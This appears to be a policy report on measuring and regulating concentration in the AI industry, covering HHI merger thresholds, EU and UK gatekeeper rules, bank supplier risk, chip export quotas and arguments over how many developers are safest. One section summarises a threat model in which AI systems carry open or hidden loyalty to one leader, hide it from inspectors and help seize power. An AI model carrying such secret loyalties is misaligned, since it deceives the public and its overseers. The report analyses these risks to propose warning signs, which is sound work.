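Benchmarks for output pluralism measure whether models express the views people hold. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes two. OvertonBench uses people's judgements to measure how many viewpoints a model represents. PluralEval extracts opinions from online discussions, groups similar ones, and has a language model check which groups an answer covers. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* adds VITAL, which covers disagreements in healthcare, and warns that a benchmark can detect a missing view only if its own sources contain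 that view. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) points out that existing coverage studies don't discuss which topics models leave out, or the consequences of leaving them out.

These benchmarks would be more useful for studying concentration if they reported combined coverage. Suppose a question has ten reasonable answers and each of the five models covers six. Average coverage is 60 per cent whichever six each one covers. If all five cover the same six, the other four answers are missing from the whole market. If they cover different sets of six, somebody who consults several models may find all ten.

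### When a share becomes control

Political power, like voting power, has thresholds. Suppose a state buys a fifth of its military AI from each of five developers. In one case, five separate commands control the systems, and each system refuses illegal orders. In the other, all the systems obey the head of state, even when the orders are illegal. The HHI of suppliers is 2,000 in both cases, but in the second, one person could use all the systems to override everybody else.

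Forethought's argument that AI could make such a seizure of power easier begins with the fact that rulers have always needed other people. Soldiers, officials and workers can refuse to cooperate, which limits what any small group can do. If AI systems could do all of their work, a leader would no longer need their consent. Forethought identifies three developments that would make a coup more likely:

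- **Open loyalty to a leader.** An institution replaces its staff with AI systems that put one person's instructions above the law.
- **Hidden loyalty.** Somebody who controls the development of AI makes systems that appear to serve the public but secretly serve that person. Each generation of systems could pass the loyalty on to the next.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people have much better AI than everybody else for planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons research.

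Exclusive access can arise in two ways. The number of leading projects may shrink because of rising costs, faster progress by the leader or a government takeover. Access may also narrow within a project if AI replaces the researchers who now need to use the project's best models. Only the first change would affect an HHI calculated by developer. Forethought considers the risk much higher with a single leading project but still serious with several.

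All of this requires AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, when Forethought published the report, and the first two developments also require governments or armies to rely on it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts it must explain why the usual means of correction would fail. Forethought's explanation is that AI would replace the people who could refuse. The disagreement is then about whether institutions would allow that replacement. Armies are cautious and would test such systems carefully, but Forethought argues that a war or an arms race could rush them. It adds that a developer far ahead of its inspectors might be able to hide an AI system's loyalties from them.

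Another objection is that rivals soon catch up. Public leads have often lasted only a few months, and people with similar AI could keep one another in check. This is a good reason to doubt that a lead would last, but not decisive, because a few months would matter more if AI began to speed up its own development. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a country or company could make a temporary lead permanent by using it to obtain patents on a huge scale or shape regulation in its favour. On the other hand, powerful capabilities are harder to monitor when they are widely spread.

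The focus on future AI may also be too narrow. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares existing systems under different kinds of government and finds that the features that help authoritarian rule, such as large merged collections of personal data and gaps in oversight, don't depend on advanced AI and also occur in democracies. Some of the conditions for abuse can therefore be measured already, although none of this makes a sudden coup more likely.

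Two numbers would distinguish the two armies above. The first is the largest share of the systems that one person can direct, and the second is the size of the smallest group that could direct enough of them to prevail. Nobody knows what share is enough, so a researcher should calculate the second number for several thresholds. If the threshold were 30 per cent, two commanders in the first army would have to conspire and overcome the systems' refusal of illegal orders, while in the second army the head of state could prevail alone.

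| Warning sign | What could be observed | What might stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A developer keeps its best models for itself | Dates of first internal use and release | Models it never announces |
| Few people have unrestricted access | Access rules and logs, if auditors can see them | Exceptions for executives |
| AI replaces the research staff | Staff numbers and how the developer uses its computing | Whether the remaining staff can object |
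| Government AI obeys one office | Contracts, laws and rules of command | Secret military systems |
| AI has a hidden loyalty | Whether independent experts have looked for one | The loyalty itself |

Most of these signs have innocent explanations. A developer may keep a dangerous model internal to protect the public, as some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI want, but this also creates the exclusive access that Forethought fears. Forethought recommends sharing such capabilities with several independent parties. A record of who has access to each unreleased model, and whether any of them could publicly object to its use, would therefore be more informative than the release date alone.

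## How governments use concentration figures, and whether lower is better

Governments can use concentration figures to shift the burden of proof in a merger case, to help decide whether to supervise a company more closely, or to limit how many chips a country may buy. Each use assumes that the figure measures the harm the government cares about. Most also assume that less concentration is better, which some people who worry about AI safety dispute.

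### Merger review

American law prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. Under the 2023 Merger Guidelines, the FTC and the Department of Justice presume that a merger between competitors is illegal if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800. The 2010 guidelines had set these thresholds at 200 and 2,500 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The 2023 presumption also applies if the merged firm would have more than 30 per cent of the market and the HHI would rise by more than 100 points.

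These thresholds remained in place after the change of administration. In *Merger Guidelines*, a memo to FTC staff, the agency's chairman, Ferguson (2025), kept the 2023 guidelines in effect until the agencies adopt a revision, arguing that guidelines lose their value if every new government rewrites them. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) reports that the guidelines were still shaping reviews in July 2026. ITIF's *The Merger Guidelines Memoranda* (2025) called Ferguson's decision a blunder and the concern about rising concentration "misplaced".

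The earlier example of an invented market for AI services illustrates the effect of the thresholds. OpenAI had 25 per cent of that market, Google and Anthropic 20 each, Microsoft 10 and Amazon 5, and the HHI was 1,590.

| Full merger | Change in HHI | HHI afterwards | Presumed illegal, 2010 rule | Presumed illegal, 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon + Anthropic | 200 | 1,790 | No | No |
| Microsoft + OpenAI | 500 | 2,090 | No | Yes |
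| Google + Anthropic | 800 | 2,390 | No | Yes |

Amazon's purchase of Anthropic falls 10 points short of the threshold for the presumption. If Amazon's share were 6 per cent and the small firms' shares slightly lower, the HHI after the merger would be about 1,840 and the presumption would apply. Nobody knows AI market shares to within one percentage point, so a result this close to the threshold should be given little weight.

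The guidelines do not bind courts, but Hovenkamp's *Merger Law* (2026) traces the idea of a presumption to the Supreme Court's 1963 decision on a merger of two Philadelphia banks. The merged bank would have had at least 30 per cent of the market, and the two largest banks' combined share would have risen from 44 to 59 per cent. The Court held that judges must stop such a merger unless there is clear evidence that it is unlikely to harm competition. Companies whose merger crosses the threshold can therefore still defend it with such evidence. Hovenkamp adds that the increase in concentration has mattered more in practice than the 30 per cent share, because the law is about mergers that lessen competition. For the same reason, a high HHI without a merger does not break the law.

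The HHI also doesn't determine which deals companies must report to the agencies. The requirement generally covers deals worth more than $133.9 million, subject to further tests and exemptions, and Chambers notes that the reporting thresholds include no test of market share. The agencies can still investigate smaller deals.

### Why a high HHI doesn't prove market power

In the standard model used earlier to adjust for shared ownership, the average profit margin is the HHI (as a fraction) divided by ε, the sensitivity of demand to price. An HHI of 2,000 is 0.2 as a fraction, so the average margin is 20 per cent if ε is 1 but only 5 per cent if ε is 4. Firms in equally concentrated markets can therefore have very different power over prices, depending on how easily customers can do without the product. If firms compete by undercutting one another instead of by choosing how much to sell, even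 two equal firms with identical products and costs may earn almost nothing above cost.

Economists mostly accept this point. Akimitsu cites Berry and colleagues (2019), who warn against inferring market power directly from concentration and favor studying particular industries instead. He also cites Syverson (2019), who notes that estimates of markups from company accounts rest on strong assumptions, so profit figures aren't an easy alternative.

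The HHI is even less informative about deals between a supplier and its customer. Suppose one company controls all the chips, another controls all the cloud services that use them, and neither has any other costs. If customers buy 100 − P units at price P, a single company owning both would charge 50. As separate companies, the chipmaker charges the cloud company 50, and the cloud company adds its own margin and charges 75. A merger would cut the price by a third while leaving the HHI at 10,000 in both markets. Joseph Spengler described this effect in 1950. If there were rival cloud companies, however, the merged firm might refuse to sell them chips, and the HHI wouldn't show that either. Many of the largest AI deals, including the partnerships the FTC examined, are between a supplier and a customer.

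The European Commission may soon give more weight to arguments for size when it reviews mergers. In April 2026 it published draft merger guidelines that acknowledge the benefits of scale, resilience and innovation, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *EC Announces Wide-Ranging Reform of Merger Guidelines* (2026). Law360's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul* reports that the Commission plans to finalise them by the end of the year. An AI company could then argue that a merger would help it compete with American or Chinese rivals. That claim can't be tested with an HHI for Europe, because it is about world markets.

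A fall in AI investment could bring many such cases at once. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) warns that dominant firms could absorb struggling rivals unless regulators act first. The hard cases would be laboratories likely to close anyway, since blocking their purchase would not preserve a competitor.

### Rules for digital gatekeepers

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets standing rules for large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, and doesn't use the HHI. A company normally qualifies if it has annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and its service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. These thresholds measure size, so a platform could meet all of them in a market with five equal rivals.

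The thresholds fit social networks better than cloud services, whose customers are mostly organisations. A hospital that rents computing from Amazon may count as one business user even if every patient depends on that computing. The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026) reports that Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft's Azure, the two largest cloud providers in the EU, missed the numerical criteria but that the Commission provisionally found in June that they were gatekeepers anyway.

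On 8 December 2026, the European Commission finalised its designation of Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services as the first gatekeepers for cloud computing (*Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). Data Governance Signal's *Commission designates AWS and Microsoft Azure as the first DMA gatekeepers* says the decision weighed size, user numbers, lock-in and the cost of switching, and found that proprietary technical features make it hard for customers to leave. These factors bear more directly on dependence than any market share does. Using them also gives the Commission more discretion and companies more to argue about in court.

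Designation gives the two companies six months to comply with rules on moving data and switching between software services, and they face fines of up to 10 per cent of global turnover if they don't (Kirkwood, 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*). A separate inquiry into whether the DMA suits cloud services is still open. The designation doesn't establish that either company has overcharged anyone, and it wouldn't by itself justify breaking one up.

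The DMA's list of services, as adopted in 2022, includes cloud computing, search engines and virtual assistants, but has no separate category for AI models. The DMA can apply to AI through the cloud service that hosts a model or the search engine that contains one. A developer with a very capable model but no such platform would be harder to regulate under the DMA.

Under a 2024 British law, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can designate a large company only if it finds that the company has "substantial and entrenched market power" and a position of strategic significance in a digital activity. In October 2025 the CMA designated Google in general search. The designation included the AI-written summaries in Google's results but not the Gemini assistant, so which AI products the rules covered again depended on the market definition.

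In July 2025 a CMA inquiry recommended that the authority consider giving Amazon and Microsoft the same status in cloud services. It found that each had 30 to 40 per cent of British customers' spending. Together, those two shares would contribute between 1,800 and 3,200 points to the HHI. Akimitsu's worldwide figure for cloud infrastructure is 1,410, so a regulator that relied on it would have underestimated how concentrated its own market was.

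### Banks that share an AI supplier

Financial regulators worry less about prices than about many banks losing the same service on the same day. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) proposes indicators for this risk. The Board coordinates national financial authorities, and its proposals are not binding. It groups the indicators by the question they help to answer:

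- **Dependence:** the share of AI applications that come from outside suppliers, run on outside computers or use pre-trained models.
- **Criticality:** registers of services whose failure could stop a bank's essential operations.
- **Concentration:** the number of critical services that depend on one supplier or on several "closely connected" ones, suppliers' market shares, and exposure to particular countries.
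- **Substitutability:** the cost and time of switching, and how many competitive alternatives exist.
- **Systemic importance:** the number of major institutions, and the share of the sector's assets, that depend on outside AI for critical operations.

The last group corrects a weakness of simple counts. Suppose a country has 100 banks, and the ten largest own 80 per cent of all bank assets. An AI supplier that serves only those ten has 10 per cent of the banks as customers, but its failure could disrupt institutions with 80 per cent of the assets.

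British survey data show why criticality should be recorded separately from concentration. The three most-cited suppliers of AI models made up 44 per cent of the suppliers that firms named in 2024, up from 18 per cent in 2022. Outside suppliers implemented a third of all AI uses, but firms rated only about 16 per cent of these outsourced uses as highly important (about 5 per cent of all uses). Concentration was therefore rising quickly in a service that most firms could apparently still manage without. But the firms rated importance themselves, and they may not know what else depends on a tool until it fails.

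The Board surveyed its members and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Fewer than half collected monitoring data every year, none more often, and the Board found little evidence that any examined substitutability in depth. Some firms also count a bought model that they have modified as the supplier's, while others count it as their own. These figures could therefore justify asking a bank for an exit plan, but not ranking countries by their dependence on AI suppliers.

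A bank can have too many suppliers as well as too few. The Board warns that relying on a large number of them makes systems more complex and harder to manage, so the bank with the lowest supplier concentration isn't necessarily the safest.

### Limits on chips by country

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled how much AI computing most countries could import from the United States. Eighteen allies faced few limits, while China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes remained largely shut out. Each of the roughly 120 countries in between had a default quota through 2027 of 790 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has about 15,800 units (1,979 × 8), so the quota equaled about 50,000 H100s.

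The rule also set limits as shares of a company's AI computing. An approved company from the United States or an allied country could put at most 25 per cent of its AI computing outside the first tier and at most 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country. American companies had to keep at least half in the United States. Such limits restrict how a company divides its computing among countries but do not cap the amount. A company with a million chips could place 70,000 in one middle-tier country, or 140,000 if it doubled its total.

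A country's quota counted chips by location, which is only one of the levels of control distinguished earlier. It couldn't show whether 50,000 chips in a country served its government, a local start-up or an American cloud company's customers elsewhere. The rule was meant to keep the most advanced AI in the United States and allied countries and away from China, not to disperse it.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before most of the requirements were to take effect, and then negotiated with individual countries. In November 2025 it approved sales to companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. At about 2.5 H100s per chip, each approval was equivalent to nearly 90,000 H100s, well above the old default quota. The new policy's only general ceiling was a ratio between Chinese and American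 sales. A January 2026 rule allowed case-by-case sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 if the volume of a product going to China did not exceed half of what American customers received.

### Minimum scores in public purchasing

Mushkani proposes that buyers set minimum AIPI scores, which would turn a research index into a condition for winning contracts. A public hospital could justifiably reject a supplier with no appeals process, because patients need one. Rejecting a supplier that scored 0.49 in favour of one that scored 0.51 would be much harder to defend, given how wide the ranges in the pilot were.

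A minimum score also encourages companies to look for the easiest points. The invented company scored earlier had an evidence score of 0.42, and each of its 16 indicators was worth about 0.06. To pass a minimum of 0.5, it could publish a whistleblowing policy and figures on the make-up of its team, which would raise its score to 0.55 if both earned full marks. Both documents might be useful, but neither would give patients any say over the system. Mushkani's other suggestion, using the index as a checklist, is therefore safer.

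### How a target distorts its measure

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The HHI would be easy to distort if a government rewarded low values and accepted companies' own accounts of which firms were independent. Suppose one developer has 40 per cent of a market and three others have 20 per cent each, giving an HHI of 2,800. The largest then splits on paper into four companies, each with 10 per cent of the market and all with the same owner, computers and management. The HHI falls to 1,600 and the effective number rises from 3.6 to 6.25, although customers have the same choices as before.

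Counting companies by their ultimate parent prevents this trick. American merger notification rules already do this. According to Chambers, they treat a parent as controlling a company if the parent holds at least half the voting shares or has a contractual right to appoint at least half the directors. The DMA likewise forbids companies from dividing up a service to stay under its thresholds.

Owners can arrange their shareholdings to avoid a fixed definition of control, though. The owner of the four companies could sell 51 per cent of each to thousands of small investors and keep 49 per cent. It would then fall short of the shareholding test but could still win almost every vote. Regulators can look past the formal test when they analyse competition, but somebody compiling a public index from company registers probably couldn't.

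AI companies have already adapted to thresholds and formal definitions. In 2022, American export rules restricted powerful chips that exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia then sold China the A800, which matched the restricted A100's computing speed but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. The government changed the criteria a year later. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI start-up Inflection and reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly to license its models. Inflection still existed, so a count of developers wouldn't have changed. The CMA still treated the deal as a merger, but cleared it.

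These cases suggest that regulators should revise thresholds regularly and check them against measures that companies can't alter as easily. For the split that existed only on paper, regulators could check whether the four companies ever bid against one another.

### The case for more developers

One reason to want many developers is that each can check the others. The most extreme version of this argument is that a small group with exclusive access to AI could seize power. Marciniak gives a more everyday version, that university researchers without much computing power may be unable to reproduce or challenge what companies claim about their most advanced systems. If the only people who can test a model depend on its developer for access, a false claim about its safety could go unchallenged for a long time. Marciniak also says that concentration does not in itself violate anyone's rights,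 and that competition policy needs to be combined with public research capacity, a role for workers and effective ways to appeal.

Resilience is another reason to prefer lower concentration. Akimitsu cites Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), who found that natural disasters that hit suppliers caused large losses for their customers, mainly when the input was specific and hard to replace. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related argument about safety policy in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think restricting powerful AI to a few hands would be hard to enforce and would create single points of failure. They would rather strengthen society's defences and let defenders use the technology too.

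Having more developers also means more places where somebody can object or try something different, provided the developers listen to outsiders and their models aren't all alike.

### The case for fewer

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman use a mathematical model to argue that rivalry can be dangerous. In the model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will be safe if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, and each regards a rival's victory as no better than a disaster.

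If all teams choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount d raises its chance of winning to about 1/n + d/μ. Its chance of winning safely becomes:

(1/n + d/μ) × (s − d)

A team can improve this chance by slightly cutting its safety level, s, whenever s is above μ/n, where n is the number of teams. The teams therefore end up at s = μ/n. If μ is 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, while five teams each choose 0.2. Going from two teams to five raises the probability of disaster from 50 to 80 per cent.

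The model also implies that publishing capability rankings could increase the danger. Armstrong and his co-authors found that the danger rises when teams know more about their own and one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to take fewer safety precautions.

The result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. In the model, there is one prize, and customers and regulators can't punish a careless team before the race ends. But companies selling AI to hospitals or banks may win business by being safer. A single developer is also harmless in the model, because a team with no rivals has no reason to skimp on safety. The model leaves out the possibility that the winner will use a perfectly safe AI against everybody else, which is what supporters of dispersal fear most.

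Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson considered this trade-off in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They thought it unclear whether merging Western projects would reduce racing, since a merger would end rivalry between American companies but might provoke China to race harder. A merger would also concentrate power, and on balance they opposed it. Their point about China seems the most persuasive reply to the racing argument, because the number of developers in one country is a poor guide to the rivalry between two countries.

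Fewer developers might also be easier to oversee. Akimitsu cites Sastry and colleagues (2024), who argue that computing power is an unusually good place to apply rules, partly because so few companies make the chips. With five developers, an inspector has five sites to understand, and 10 pairs of developers could disagree over a common limit. The number of pairs rises to 1,225 with 50 developers.

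Having few firms also makes harmful agreements easier. Hovenkamp notes that one school of economists came to justify merger control mainly by the risk that fewer firms could fix prices more easily. AI companies have asked for exemptions from antitrust law so they can agree to limit development, and Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson doubts their sincerity. A narrow exemption could let companies agree on tests and pauses while still forbidding them to discuss prices or customers. Regulators would have to monitor the talks, because a pause also protects the leading company's position.

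The strongest argument for having fewer developers is the spread of dangerous capabilities. If each of n developers has an independent 5 per cent chance of releasing something it shouldn't, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. This is 5 per cent for one developer, 23 per cent for five and 64 per cent for twenty. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called a version of this problem the "unilateralist's curse".

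Adding developers lowers the risk, however, when a harm requires every developer to fail. If any one of five developers could expose a dangerous flaw, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of missing it, the chance that all five miss it is 0.05⁵, about one in three million. Real developers make similar mistakes, so the benefit would be much smaller. Whether more developers raise or lower the risk still depends on whether one actor is enough to cause the harm or enough to prevent it. One developer is enough to release instructions for a weapon, but rivals may be able to stop a developer from seizing power if they have comparable AI and are willing to resist.

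A government can therefore want many developers of ordinary models but few holders of the most dangerous capabilities, provided that several independent parties can inspect those holders. A single HHI target couldn't express this policy.

### Dispersal between rivals and allies

Open-weight models from China reduce dependence on American companies, but some American politicians think they create a new dependence. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) describes a report in which the Republican chairs of two House committees call the wide adoption of these models a security risk. They name Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the users, and warn that replacing the models later could take years. They want to keep the models out of federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure, and to support American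 open models.

The Financial Stability Board views the spread of open-weight models more favourably, because a bank can store such a model on its own computers and depend less on any one supplier. Both views can be right. A Chinese developer can't remotely switch off a copy on a bank's own machines, but the model might contain hidden flaws, and the developer could stop releasing new versions.

Excluding Chinese models would raise concentration by country. If OpenRouter dropped them and the other shares stayed in proportion, America's share of OpenRouter's traffic would rise from a third to 97 per cent, and the HHI by country would rise from about 5,450 to 9,400. This goes much further than the chairs propose, but it shows that a policy meant to reduce one country's leverage can increase another's. Other governments may object to that even if Americans do not.

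In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper written with Teddy Tawil, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) propose spreading computing among friendly countries by having democracies pool their sites, electricity, capital and supply chains. They report that nearly three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, while Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known ones in operation. They argue that the countries that host AI will shape its values and uses, and that authoritarian governments are more likely to hide failures, which would make accidents more likely.

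Whether such a coalition would reduce concentration depends on who counts as one actor. Suppose America has 75 per cent of the world's computing, China has 15 and five American allies have 2 each, and that the coalition changes these shares to 60 for America, 10 for China and 6 for each ally.

| Who counts as one actor | HHI before | HHI after |
|---|---|---|
| Each country | 5,870 | 3,880 |
| The coalition and China | 7,450 | 8,200 |

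The allies would gain a real alternative to American data centres, and the coalition would have more leverage over everyone else. Which row matters more depends on whether the members would act together in a dispute, and allies have often disagreed about export controls.

In the paper's own financial model, the speed of getting a data centre running matters more than electricity prices or tax breaks. A one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American site over $500 million across its life. The two most attractive countries are the United States and the United Arab Emirates, which is not a democracy. Germany, a democracy, comes last because its projects take longest. Unless Germany and similar countries speed up permits and grid connections, companies choosing sites for profit would tend to build data centres outside the coalition or in the United States, which already has the most.
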